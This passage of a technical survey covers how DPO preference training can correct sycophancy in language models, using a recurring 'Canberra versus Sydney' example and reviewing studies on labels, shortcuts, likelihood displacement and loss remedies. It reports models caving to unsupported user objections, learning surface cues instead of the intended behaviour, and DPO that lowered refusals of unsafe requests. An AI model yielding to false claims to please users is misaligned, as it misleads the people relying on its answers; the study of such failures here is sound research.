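Some of the favorable evidence may also be overstated. Vu and colleagues measured average reward with the same reward models that had supplied the labels. Their error ranges come from repeated evaluation seeds, so they don't capture variation between training runs, where the worst failures in *Random Is Hard to Beat* appeared. They report rewards and win rates, which would not necessarily reveal a loss of general ability. These limits make a gain of a few tenths of a point hard to trust, but the gain for Qwen3.5-9B on two objectives is large enough to take seriously.

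For the Canberra flaw, buying separate labels for each objective seems promising, with objectives such as keeping correct answers and accepting valid corrections. Vu and colleagues found that leaving out pairs on which objectives disagreed lowered the average reward in all nine combinations. The model may need exactly those pairs to learn when to stop defending its answer. Neither they nor Han and colleagues tested a rare, named flaw, so random pairs on well-chosen prompts remain the sensible starting point.

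### Labels from the model itself

The cheapest way to label new preference pairs is to have the model being corrected rank its own responses. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a DPO-trained model writes new responses, ranks them by its own implicit reward and trains on the resulting pairs. The method, called DICE, also adjusts the scores for length. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 8% for both base models, without new human labels or an outside reward model.

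DICE is a poor choice for removing a flaw that came from the original preference data. If the old pairs left the Sydney reply with an implicit reward 2 points higher than the Canberra reply's, the model will label Sydney as the better answer every time, and more rounds would strengthen the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also found that a DPO model was a worse teacher than a separate reward model, even on ordinary preferences. DICE is better suited to reinforcing behavior that the model already ranks correctly but doesn't produce often enough.

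### Labels from dissatisfied users

Users often tell an assistant that something is wrong by complaining, correcting it or asking again. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns this feedback into preference pairs. Its data came from 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT, where a GPT-4-based method had found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in only 5%. The reply that displeased the user becomes the rejected response. The model being trained writes the chosen response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve.

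After two rounds on about 11,000 such cases, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 9 points, but only by 3 after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably explain much of that gain. Iterative DPO on the same conversations lowered both the WildBench score and the raw win rate.

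No judge checks that the new reply is better than the old one. On average it probably is, because the model has read what the user disliked. But if a user wrongly objects that Canberra is not Australia's capital, a detector could easily count that as dissatisfaction. The correct reply would then become the rejected response, and the chosen one would be whatever the model writes when told to improve on it, quite possibly Sydney. Complaints are therefore an easy source of prompts for this flaw, but it is dangerous to rely on them for labels. A developer can instead keep the conversations and have a separate judge compare the replies.

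The rejected replies in this experiment also came from ChatGPT rather than the model being trained, which makes the pairs partly off-policy. A company that collects complaints about its own assistant would have rejected replies that more closely match its model's output, as long as it trains on them before the assistant changes much.

### Labels from machines and rules

Using a separate language model as the judge avoids some of these problems but introduces its own biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared people and five language models on 30 pairs, each with one response in markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the models chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. With 30 pairs, 17 points is only about five choices, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, a judge with this bias would favor headings and bullet points in thousands of pairs meant to correct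 something else. As with length, the preference could build up over rounds. Having people label a small sample of the same pairs is a cheap way to detect it.

Labeling pairs by rule avoids favoring particular formatting, and it costs almost nothing when answers can be checked. In six rounds, Tu and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. Their model's average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2%, about the level of the reinforcement-learning models they compared it with, which scored between 46.0% and 48.8%.

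Rule-based labels don't help every model equally. One round of training on such labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four math benchmarks from 56.7% to 63.0%, but raised Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Like Phi-2 in Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama may have written too few good responses to learn from. The developer also still needs another judge for everything the rule can't check. For example, a rule that checks for "Canberra" accepts a reply that keeps the right answer but insults the user for doubting it.

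## Experiments that target one behavior

Experiments that target a single behavior give the most direct evidence on whether a correction works and leaves other behaviors unchanged. In most of them, about a thousand preference pairs or fewer changed the target behavior substantially. Avoiding changes to other behaviors was harder. In two models that already resisted pressure well, DPO made the flaw worse.

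### Objections with and without evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured two behaviors in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, because a model that never changes its answer would pass any test for caving in. In "unsupported yielding", the model starts with a correct answer and drops it after a message such as "I think the answer is Sydney. Are you sure?" In "rational updating", the model starts with a wrong answer and corrects it after reading a note that supports the right one. The researchers presented each note both as a reference note and as the user's own claim.

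The experiments tested four open models on TruthfulQA and three other question sets: PopQA (questions about obscure people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to mark true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems with five options). Before training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer 70.5% of the time on average, and Qwen3-8B did so 17.1% of the time. When the models had answered wrongly and were given the reference note, they corrected themselves in 54–64% of cases.

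For each model, the researchers built 233 to 1,006 "anti-pressure" pairs that favor keeping a correct answer, and 786 to 986 pairs that favor updating on evidence. They ran DPO on each set alone and on both together. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1 in percentage points. In the updating columns, the first number is for the reference note and the second is for the user's claim.

| Question set | Yielding, anti-pressure pairs | Updating, anti-pressure pairs | Yielding, both sets | Updating, both sets |
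|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

On PopQA, the anti-pressure pairs improved both behaviors. On EX-FEVER, they made the model less likely to cave in but removed most of its ability to accept a correction. The form of the answers may explain the difference. EX-FEVER has only two possible answers, so caving in and correcting a mistake both mean switching to the other option. On PopQA, correcting a mistake means taking a name from the note, which is quite unlike caving in. TruthfulQA also has fixed options, but Llama-3.1 updated on only 15.6% of its notes before training, so its ability to accept corrections could not fall much further.

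Adding the updating pairs removed the damage on EX-FEVER and kept most of the benefit. Across all four models, the anti-pressure pairs alone reduced yielding without hurting updating in 3 of 16 combinations of model and question set. With both sets, yielding fell and both measures of updating improved in 9 of 16. This is the best evidence that a correction should include pairs for the neighboring behavior, although the combined sets were also larger (1,211 pairs against 336 for Llama-3.1).

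The joint pairs did not always protect updating. In Llama-3.2-3B, updating on the reference notes still fell by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER and 17.7 on AQuA. Some of the other trade-offs that Ma and colleagues count are tiny, such as a half-point drop for Gemma-3-4B. TruthfulQA's test set has only about 120 questions, so a single changed answer moves Llama-3.1's yielding rate by nearly two points. Ma and colleagues also report no measure of variation between training runs. But none of this could plausibly explain a 50-point drop on EX-FEVER, whose test set has 1,000 claims.

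### Models that DPO made worse

Qwen3 gave in least often before training, and training on the anti-pressure pairs made it give in more often on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Training on both sets of pairs still made it give in more often on three of the four.

The anti-pressure pairs seem to come from conversations in which the model had already stood firm. Llama-3.1's published baseline rates imply that it kept a correct answer on 336 of the questions set aside for building pairs, which is exactly the number of its anti-pressure pairs. The same calculation gives 234 for Llama-3.2, 399 for Gemma and 1,003 for Qwen3, and the actual numbers are 233, 399 and 1,006. If the pairs do come from such conversations, only about 55 of Llama-3.1's came from EX-FEVER, although the model gave in on about 570 EX-FEVER claims. Most of Qwen3's pairs would have taught it nothing it needed,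 and the rejected replies would not have been mistakes it actually made.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies alone, with the same training settings. In Qwen3, this reduced yielding by up to 6.8 points on three of the four question sets. The harm therefore probably came from how DPO used the rejected replies, not from the chosen ones.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, saw a similar reversal in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer. The chosen reply was the model's own reply to the plain question, and the rejected reply was its reply to the version with the suggestion. This makes preference pairs without any judge. In consistency training, the alternative they propose, the rejected reply is dropped. The model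 simply learns to give its plain-question reply when the suggestion is present. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, in percent:

| Model | Before | DPO | Consistency training | Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
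| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini. One reason may be that the rejected replies, which answered the version with the suggestion, weren't necessarily bad. Gemini resisted 86% of suggestions in the test, so if the training questions were similar, about six in seven rejected replies would have been right, and DPO would have pushed the model away from them. For their experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, the researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. They describe no such filter for sycophancy. A developer can easily add one by keeping a pair only if the chosen reply is right and the rejected reply gives in.

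The last column shows the effect of training on outdated replies. Training Gemini on replies from GPT-3.5, a much older and weaker model, cut its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%. With Gemini's own fresh replies, accuracy was 89.1%. For jailbreaks, the old replies came from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemini trained on them resisted fewer attacks than with fresh replies, but it answered more harmless requests that looked harmful (87.5% against 73.1% on one test). Old data may therefore be harmful less because of its age than because a weaker model wrote it. This comparison used fine-tuning rather than DPO.

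### What the correction changes inside a model

If the same parts of a network produce both caving in and accepting evidence, a correction aimed at one would also affect the other. Ma and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contribute to each behavior. On TruthfulQA, the top 50 neurons for caving in and the top 50 for accepting evidence shared 32 to 45 neurons, depending on the model, while chance would give almost none. The researchers also measured the average direction in which each kind of message moves a model's internal state. The similarity of the two directions was between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

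The top 5,000 neurons do matter for each behavior. Researchers ran the model without a follow-up message but copied in the activations these neurons had shown with one. On PopQA, this reproduced 63–85% of the message's effect on the answer, while copying random neurons reproduced almost nothing.

It is less clear whether the overlapping neurons explain the trade-off. Both rankings compare a conversation with a follow-up message to one without, so part of the overlap may reflect only the presence of a second message. The amount of overlap also doesn't predict which models are hard to correct. Gemma had the most overlapping neurons on every question set, yet the joint pairs improved all its measures on three of the four sets. Qwen3 had some of the lowest overlap and the worst results.

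Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asked whether anti-sycophancy training changes a model's recognition of errors or only how it responds to them. Pandey turned 500 trivia questions into 1,000 preference pairs. For each question, the user proposed a wrong answer in one prompt and the right answer in the other. The chosen reply disagreed with the wrong answer and agreed with the right one. After DPO, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey also trained two more models on the same prompts with shuffled labels, which separates the effect of the preferences from the effect of training itself.

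Pandey then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether the user was wrong, and tested it on separating false statements from true ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell after correction from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. With shuffled labels, the score barely changed. Apparently, the corrected models still distinguished false claims from true ones about as well as before, and had learned to respond to false claims differently.

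A corrected flaw could plausibly come back. Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but when Pandey removed one direction from the newer model's activations, sycophancy rose by 27 points. Ordinary users can't edit a model's activations, but further training might have a similar effect. The evidence for the DPO correction itself is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the held-out set had only 50 questions. The sycophancy rate also doesn't show whether the models began to contradict users who were right.

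### A perfect loss with little effect

A model can also learn its training pairs perfectly without losing the flaw. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that approve of whatever a user did in a personal conflict. Such questions have no answer key, so one of its comparison methods used human advice as a guide. Qwen3-8B wrote ten replies to each of 1,000 questions, and a judge decided whether each of these replies, and the human reply, endorsed the user's action. The preference pairs ranked a reply that matched the human verdict above one that didn't.

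| Measure on advice questions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.471 | 0.0004 |
| Training pairs in the right order | 74% | 100% |
| Endorsement on new questions | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The endorsement rate was meant to fall but rose from 82.6% to 89.4%, though the error ranges overlap, so the rise may be due to chance. People endorsed the user about half the time. The rate counts only replies that clearly took a side, which were fewer than one in eight for the untrained model. The starting endorsement rate is for the untrained model, while the figures for loss and order are averages over the first and third passes through the data.

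The same method worked on statements in which the user intends to cause harm, reducing endorsement from 52.3% to 8.4%. For these statements, the preferred verdict was always critical, so a single rule covered every pair. On the advice questions, the right verdict depended on the details, and each label was based on one person's reply. The model could probably reduce the loss more easily by memorizing the 1,000 cases than by learning when criticism is fair. The Canberra flaw resembles the advice questions because the right reply to an objection depends on whether the objection is correct.

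The researchers' own method works better. The model imagines other people affected by the user's action, and a reply is preferred only if none of them would find it unacceptable. The researchers also add a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen reply. On the questions they used for tuning, endorsement was 80.2% without this term and 57.3% with it at the chosen weight, compared with 52.7% for people. A larger weight lowered it to 33.2%.

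The method also had a side effect: the model sometimes replied as a character in the user's story and described its own hurt feelings. It did this in 26.7% of replies to statements of harmful intent. The researchers then sampled new replies, labeled the ones in an assistant's voice as better, and trained the model again. The rate fell to 4.9%, while endorsement of harmful plans stayed at about 3%. The models' scores on a test of instruction following did not fall significantly. In this small case, the extra round removed most of the flaw without undoing the earlier correction.

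### One counseling skill traded for another

In motivational interviewing, a style of counseling, a client who came to discuss drinking less may start to argue against it. The counselor should accept the client's view without dropping the subject. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) describe two ways a counselor can fail, confrontation (lecturing the client) and capitulation (giving up on the goal). They trained three open models with DPO and varied only which of these failures the rejected replies showed.

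A judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 142 held-out conversations, choosing which reply kept better to the goal and which better respected the client. A win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well.

| Model | Training | Keeps to the goal | Respects the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Rejects confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rejects confrontation | 39% | 51% |
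| Llama-3.1-8B | Rejects confrontation | 38% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rejects capitulation | 52% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rejects both equally | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | No training, added instruction | 45% | 81% |

Penalizing confrontation made every model worse at keeping to the goal in all nine training runs, and it brought Qwen2.5 no benefit. For example, when one client protested that five or six beers were spread over a whole evening, the original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking, while the trained Qwen3 agreed that this was a good point and stopped pursuing it. Penalizing capitulation had almost no effect because the models capitulated in fewer than 9% of their own replies, so there was little to correct.

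The results also depend on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. When the researchers lowered β from 0.5 to 0.05, Qwen3's score for keeping to the goal fell from 40% to 26%, while its score for respecting the client rose to 73%. A developer who gets a good result on the target behavior with a small β should therefore check more carefully for side effects.

The judge is a weak point in this study. Three people with counseling training barely agreed on whether a single reply kept to the goal. Their majority matched the judge's choice in 76% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The added instruction also weakens the case for retraining, because it produced much more respect for the client with a smaller and statistically insignificant downside.

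### Ways to narrow a correction

The results of the counseling experiment and the joint training on objections seem to conflict on whether adding pairs for a second behavior helps, but the added pairs were different. Ma and colleagues included new conversations in which the model should change its answer, while Chen and colleagues kept the same conversations and replaced half the rejected replies with examples of a failure the models rarely produced. Pairs meant to protect a behavior probably need to come from situations where the correction would otherwise damage it, such as conversations in which the user is right.

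Another approach is to make the two replies in a pair nearly identical. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese-language models that act as therapists for autistic children. When a child gives a wrong answer, the therapist should repeat or simplify the question, but the models often accepted the answer or followed the child off the subject. The researchers had a language model rewrite each reply with as few changes as possible, then paired the original with the rewrite. An expert removed about 9% of the results, which left 912 training pairs.

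They also changed the loss so that words found only in the rejected reply count double and words that both replies share count half. The new weights apply only to the rejected reply. Let $\delta_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ for token $t$, and suppose that the two replies share an opening $S$ and then continue differently, with $W$ in the chosen reply and $L$ in the rejected one. The gap that training tries to widen becomes

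$$\sum_{S}\delta_t+\sum_{W}\delta_t-\Big(\tfrac12\sum_{S}\delta_t+2\sum_{L}\delta_t\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_{S}\delta_t+\sum_{W}\delta_t-2\sum_{L}\delta_t$$

In ordinary DPO the shared opening cancels out, so nothing in the loss keeps its probability up. Here half of it remains, so training makes the opening more likely. Lai and colleagues explain the new loss as reducing interference with shared words, but it also rewards the model for continuing to write them.

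| Qwen2.5-7B | Replies without the flaw | Repeated phrases on ordinary dialogue | Average length on ordinary dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 58.2% | 0.58% | 10.3 tokens |
| DPO | 86.8% | 4.34% | 19.3 tokens |
| TD-DPO | 92.3% | 0.94% | 10.3 tokens |

Plain DPO removed most of the flaw but made the model wordier and more repetitive in conversations that had nothing wrong with them. TD-DPO mostly avoided this. The small edits mattered less than the weights. Without the instruction to change as little as possible, the success rate fell by 2.7 points for DPO and 4.4 for TD-DPO, or five and eight replies on a test set of 182 dialogues.

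Lai and colleagues also introduced errors deliberately. They had a language model write children's replies that were likely to trigger the flaw. When the therapist model still replied well, a language model added the flaw to its reply, and they used the altered version as the rejected reply in the pair. This is a practical way to get contrasting pairs when a flaw is rare. In the counseling study, however, pairs with failures written by another model did not help. The trained models ranked about 80% of those pairs correctly but replied as before, because they would never have written the rejected replies themselves. An invented error is more likely to help if it is a small change to something the model did write, although neither study tests this directly.

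In the Canberra example, a small edit should change whether the reply gives in. If the two replies differ only in the name of the city, the model may just learn a fact about Australia.

### Cues that the training pairs share

A model can satisfy its training pairs by learning any feature that predicts the label. In the study of objections, for example, the models faced pressure without evidence only when their first answer was right, and received a note only when it was wrong. A model could therefore do perfectly by changing its answer whenever it sees a note and keeping it otherwise, without checking what the note says. The tests would not reveal this, because they follow the same pattern. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover false or conflicting evidence.

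Their results contain a hint of such a shortcut. The pressure message begins with "I think", and so does the evidence when the user presents it as a claim. After anti-pressure training, Llama-3.1's updating on AQuA fell by 18.3 points for the reference notes, but by 53.2 points for the same notes when "I think" came before them. Gemma showed a smaller version of this on PopQA, with falls of 3.4 and 15.7 points. On AQuA, Llama-3.1 seems to have learned partly to resist the phrase itself, but the wording can't be the only cause, since the model's updating on EX-FEVER collapsed with or without the phrase.

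The suggestions in Irpan and colleagues' experiment were also always wrong. A model trained on them may learn to ignore the user's opinion, or to avoid any option the user mentions, and either habit would score well on their test. The researchers warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

Pandey's pairs avoid this shortcut. The same sentence, "I believe the answer is … Am I correct?", introduces right and wrong answers equally often, so a model can't tell from the wording alone which reply is preferred. The model can still apply the correction only to that sentence and give in when users word their claim differently. Developers can guard against both problems by using each wording equally often for right and wrong answers and keeping some wordings out of training.

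### A test plan for the Canberra flaw

Suppose a developer has built pairs in which the assistant keeps a correct answer after an objection, along with pairs in which it accepts a valid correction. The test should vary the first answer and the user's message independently, so that no single cue gives away the right reply:

| Part of the test | Assistant's first answer | User's next message | Wanted reply |
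|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Right | "Are you sure?" | Keeps the answer |
| Target | Right | Insists on a wrong answer | Keeps the answer |
| Target | Right | Offers a false or irrelevant note | Keeps the answer and says why |
| Near neighbor | Wrong | Offers a note with the right answer | Corrects the answer |
| Near neighbor | Wrong | Gives the same facts as an opinion | Corrects the answer |
| Near neighbor | Wrong | "Are you sure?" | Checks again |
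| Near neighbor | Right | Agrees and asks for a shorter version | Keeps the answer and shortens it |
| Unrelated | None | Math, code, poems, ordinary requests | As good as before |

The test questions shouldn't reuse facts from training, and they should cover more than capitals. Ma and colleagues got opposite results on obscure facts and on true-or-false claims, so the developer needs both, along with some problems that require reasoning. At least one wording in each row should be new to the model. Training can also change the first answers, so it is best to compare the old and new models on conversations that already include the same first answer.

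Testing the near neighbors takes the most conversations because the developer is looking for a small loss there. If the old model accepts valid corrections 60% of the time, a test with 120 separate conversations for each model has a standard error of about 6 points on the difference, so a 5-point fall could not be distinguished from sampling noise. With 1,000 conversations each, the standard error is 2.2 points, and using the same conversations for both models usually reduces it further.

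To check the unrelated abilities, the developer should record reply length, repeated phrases, and refusals of harmless requests as well as benchmark accuracy, because several of these corrections went wrong in those areas.

The developer also needs to compare the corrected model with three alternatives. The old model with an added instruction in its prompt shows whether retraining was necessary. A model fine-tuned on only the chosen replies shows whether the rejected ones help or, as with Qwen3, do harm. A model trained with shuffled labels shows how much any training on these prompts would have changed the results. Training the correction and the two control models three times each takes nine runs, which is practical with a thousand pairs and a small model. Pandey's runs took 30 to 60 minutes each on one GPU. If the model is large, the developer may have to try the recipe on a smaller one,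 although Irpan and colleagues' results show that success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on a large one.

The developer should decide what counts as success before seeing the results. One reasonable rule is that yielding must fall by at least 20 points and no near neighbor may fall by more than 5. Under that rule, Llama-3.1 trained on anti-pressure pairs alone would pass on TruthfulQA and PopQA but fail on EX-FEVER and AQuA. If trained on both sets of pairs, it would fail only on AQuA, where yielding rose by 11.1 points.

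A developer who knows how often each situation occurs can adjust the 5-point limit. On EX-FEVER, the anti-pressure pairs prevented 32.9 mistakes per hundred unsupported objections to right answers, but caused 53.7 mistakes per hundred reference notes that corrected wrong answers. If both mistakes are equally bad, the pairs are worth using only where unsupported objections are at least 1.6 times as common as valid notes. That might be true of a quiz app, but probably not of an assistant that reads documents for its users.

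## Measurements of how corrections spread during training

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses. Both responses can become less likely in the process, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that appear in no pair. The earlier example with three replies showed that the loss permits this, and researchers who tracked probabilities during training found that it often happens.

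Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall of the chosen response "likelihood displacement". They first produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability, averaged over ten runs:

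| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also Yes, Yeah |

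The result in the first row is harmless because the model's answer still expresses agreement. In the other three rows, training on two answers with similar meanings made the opposite answer more likely.

### Why similar responses cause trouble

A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a list of numbers that represents the word. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list, so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out.

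Suppose each word has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. Let No be $(-1,0)$, Never $(-1,1)$ and Yes $(1,-1)$. If No is the chosen answer and Never the rejected one, the difference between them is $(0,-1)$, so the pair only teaches the model to be less emphatic. A small step in that direction leaves the score of No unchanged, lowers the score of Never and raises the score of Yes by the same amount. If Yes started out more likely than Never, No loses probability even though it was the chosen answer.

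For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those states over the words of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

where CHES stands for "centered hidden embedding similarity". A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training.

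They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. In every model, the higher the scores, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses became more likely. Ranking pairs by how many edits turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so two responses can be worded quite differently and still cause it.

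### How on-policy pairs weakened refusals

Displacement did serious damage when Razin and colleagues tried to make two assistants refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, the assistant wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. A refusal beat a non-refusal, and a small reward model picked the winner when both responses were of the same type. The researchers then ran DPO on these on-policy pairs.

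On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The models weren't being trained to be more helpful, so the drop wasn't a trade of safety for helpfulness.

The damage occurred because both assistants already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both sampled responses were refusals. The label on such a pair indicates which refusal is better but not whether to refuse. Training widened the gap in probability between the two refusals, but it also made the preferred refusals less likely and compliance more likely. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences between refusals weren't the cause. Training only on pairs of harmful responses also lowered refusal rates.

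This is the clearest case of on-policy pairs making a flaw worse, but sampling from the model did harm only because it produced so many pairs of the same type. The researchers also trained on responses that other models had written and people had labeled, which caused no displacement and no loss of refusals.

As correction rounds succeed, they tend to produce more pairs in which both replies are firm. Once the assistant keeps Canberra as its answer in 90% of its replies, at least 80% of its sampled pairs contain two firm replies. If a judge then prefers the friendlier reply in those pairs, training might make the assistant switch to Sydney more often, although nobody has tested this for sycophancy.

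Filtering solved the problem in the refusal experiment. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again with larger shares. A developer who labels all the pairs and then keeps 5% pays for 20 labels per training pair. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful response mostly had low scores, so a simpler filter is to keep only pairs in which exactly one response shows the flaw.

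Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat training, since DPO usually improves chat models. It matters most where probability can move to dangerous responses.

### Where the probability goes

In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derived a condition for the chosen response to lose probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise the chosen and rejected responses fastest. After one small DPO step on a pair, the chosen response's probability changes by a positive factor times

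$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

If the two directions have a similarity of 0.8 and equal lengths, this is $1-0.8=0.2$, so the chosen response gains probability. If $g_l$ is 1.5 times as long as $g_w$, it is $1-1.2=-0.2$, and the chosen response loses probability. This fits Razin and colleagues' observation that the pairs with the highest similarity scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

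The probability that leaves a rejected response tends to go to whatever the model already favors. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect". In a simple model with one score per reply, pushing down one reply raises every other reply's score in proportion to its current probability, so the favorite gains most. Suppose the assistant answers the user's objection with Sydney 70% of the time, Canberra 25% and Melbourne 5%. The table shows one large step of this kind, with no matching push on a chosen reply:

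| Reply | Before | After pushing down Melbourne | After pushing down Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 70% | 81% | 58% |
| Canberra | 25% | 18% | 36% |
| Melbourne | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Making a rare wrong reply less likely makes the common wrong reply more likely and reduces the right reply's probability by more than a quarter. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is already unlikely, and DPO makes rejected responses less likely as training continues. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same effect in models that handle images to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model has already learned to avoid.

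In a small experiment, Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained the model on five correct and five incorrect ones. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted answer more likely. The rejected replies in a correction should therefore include the assistant's most common mistake. If that mistake is Sydney, pairs that reject only Melbourne could make Sydney more likely.

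These findings qualify the advice to use dissimilar pairs. The two replies should differ in the behavior the developer wants to change, but the rejected one should still be a reply the model actually writes. An on-policy pair in which one reply stays firm and the other gives in meets both conditions.

The work described so far concerns prompts in the training data, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied new prompts in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They trained two small models on UltraFeedback and collected the finished models' replies to prompts outside the training data. Then, at each saved checkpoint, they measured whether the push toward chosen responses and the push away from rejected ones were moving the model toward those final replies.

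For new UltraFeedback prompts, the push toward chosen responses accounted for most of the effect. For helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, it dominated only at first, while the push away from rejected responses worked against it. Later these roles reversed, so replies to unfamiliar prompts came to depend heavily on the push away from rejected responses. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a defect and suggest that it may help DPO generalize. But it helps explain how pairs can change behavior they don't cover, and it is a reason to check unrelated prompts at several points in a run.

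### Remedies that change the loss

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected response. They multiply its implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-f\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

On a test set from UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues calculated that this change helps the chosen response in 71% of pairs, those where $g_w$ and $g_l$ point in broadly similar directions. It also narrowed the gap between the two responses in 82% of pairs, which means the model learns the preference less firmly. Both effects grow as $f$ gets smaller, and Yang and colleagues recommend a value close to 1. The change also weakens the original justification for DPO, because the incomputable term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both rewards have the same weight.

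Jian and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss:

$$\gamma\,\max\big(0,\ \|g_l\|-\|g_w\|\big)$$

The penalty is zero when $g_w$ is at least as long as $g_l$, which guarantees that a small step on that pair won't lower the chosen response's probability. They combine the penalty with further supervised fine-tuning. Because the penalty depends on gradients, training on it requires differentiating them again, so each step takes more computation. They also note that a model can violate the condition without getting worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the objective from which DPO is derived by replacing its KL divergence.

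The most common remedy adds a supervised fine-tuning term that directly rewards the model for making the chosen response likely. In the refusal experiment, this stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more. The term also pulls the model toward the exact wording of the chosen responses, so it suits responses that are worth imitating.

Keeping the chosen responses likely does not keep everything else intact. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using DPO with such a term. Most pairs preferred a long, detailed analysis to a shortened version without its figures and dates. The rest preferred a call to the right software tool over a call to the wrong one. Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats, using eight training runs:

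| Task | Did the pairs cover it? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | No | −0.6 points |
| Write a tool call | Yes | −3.5 points |
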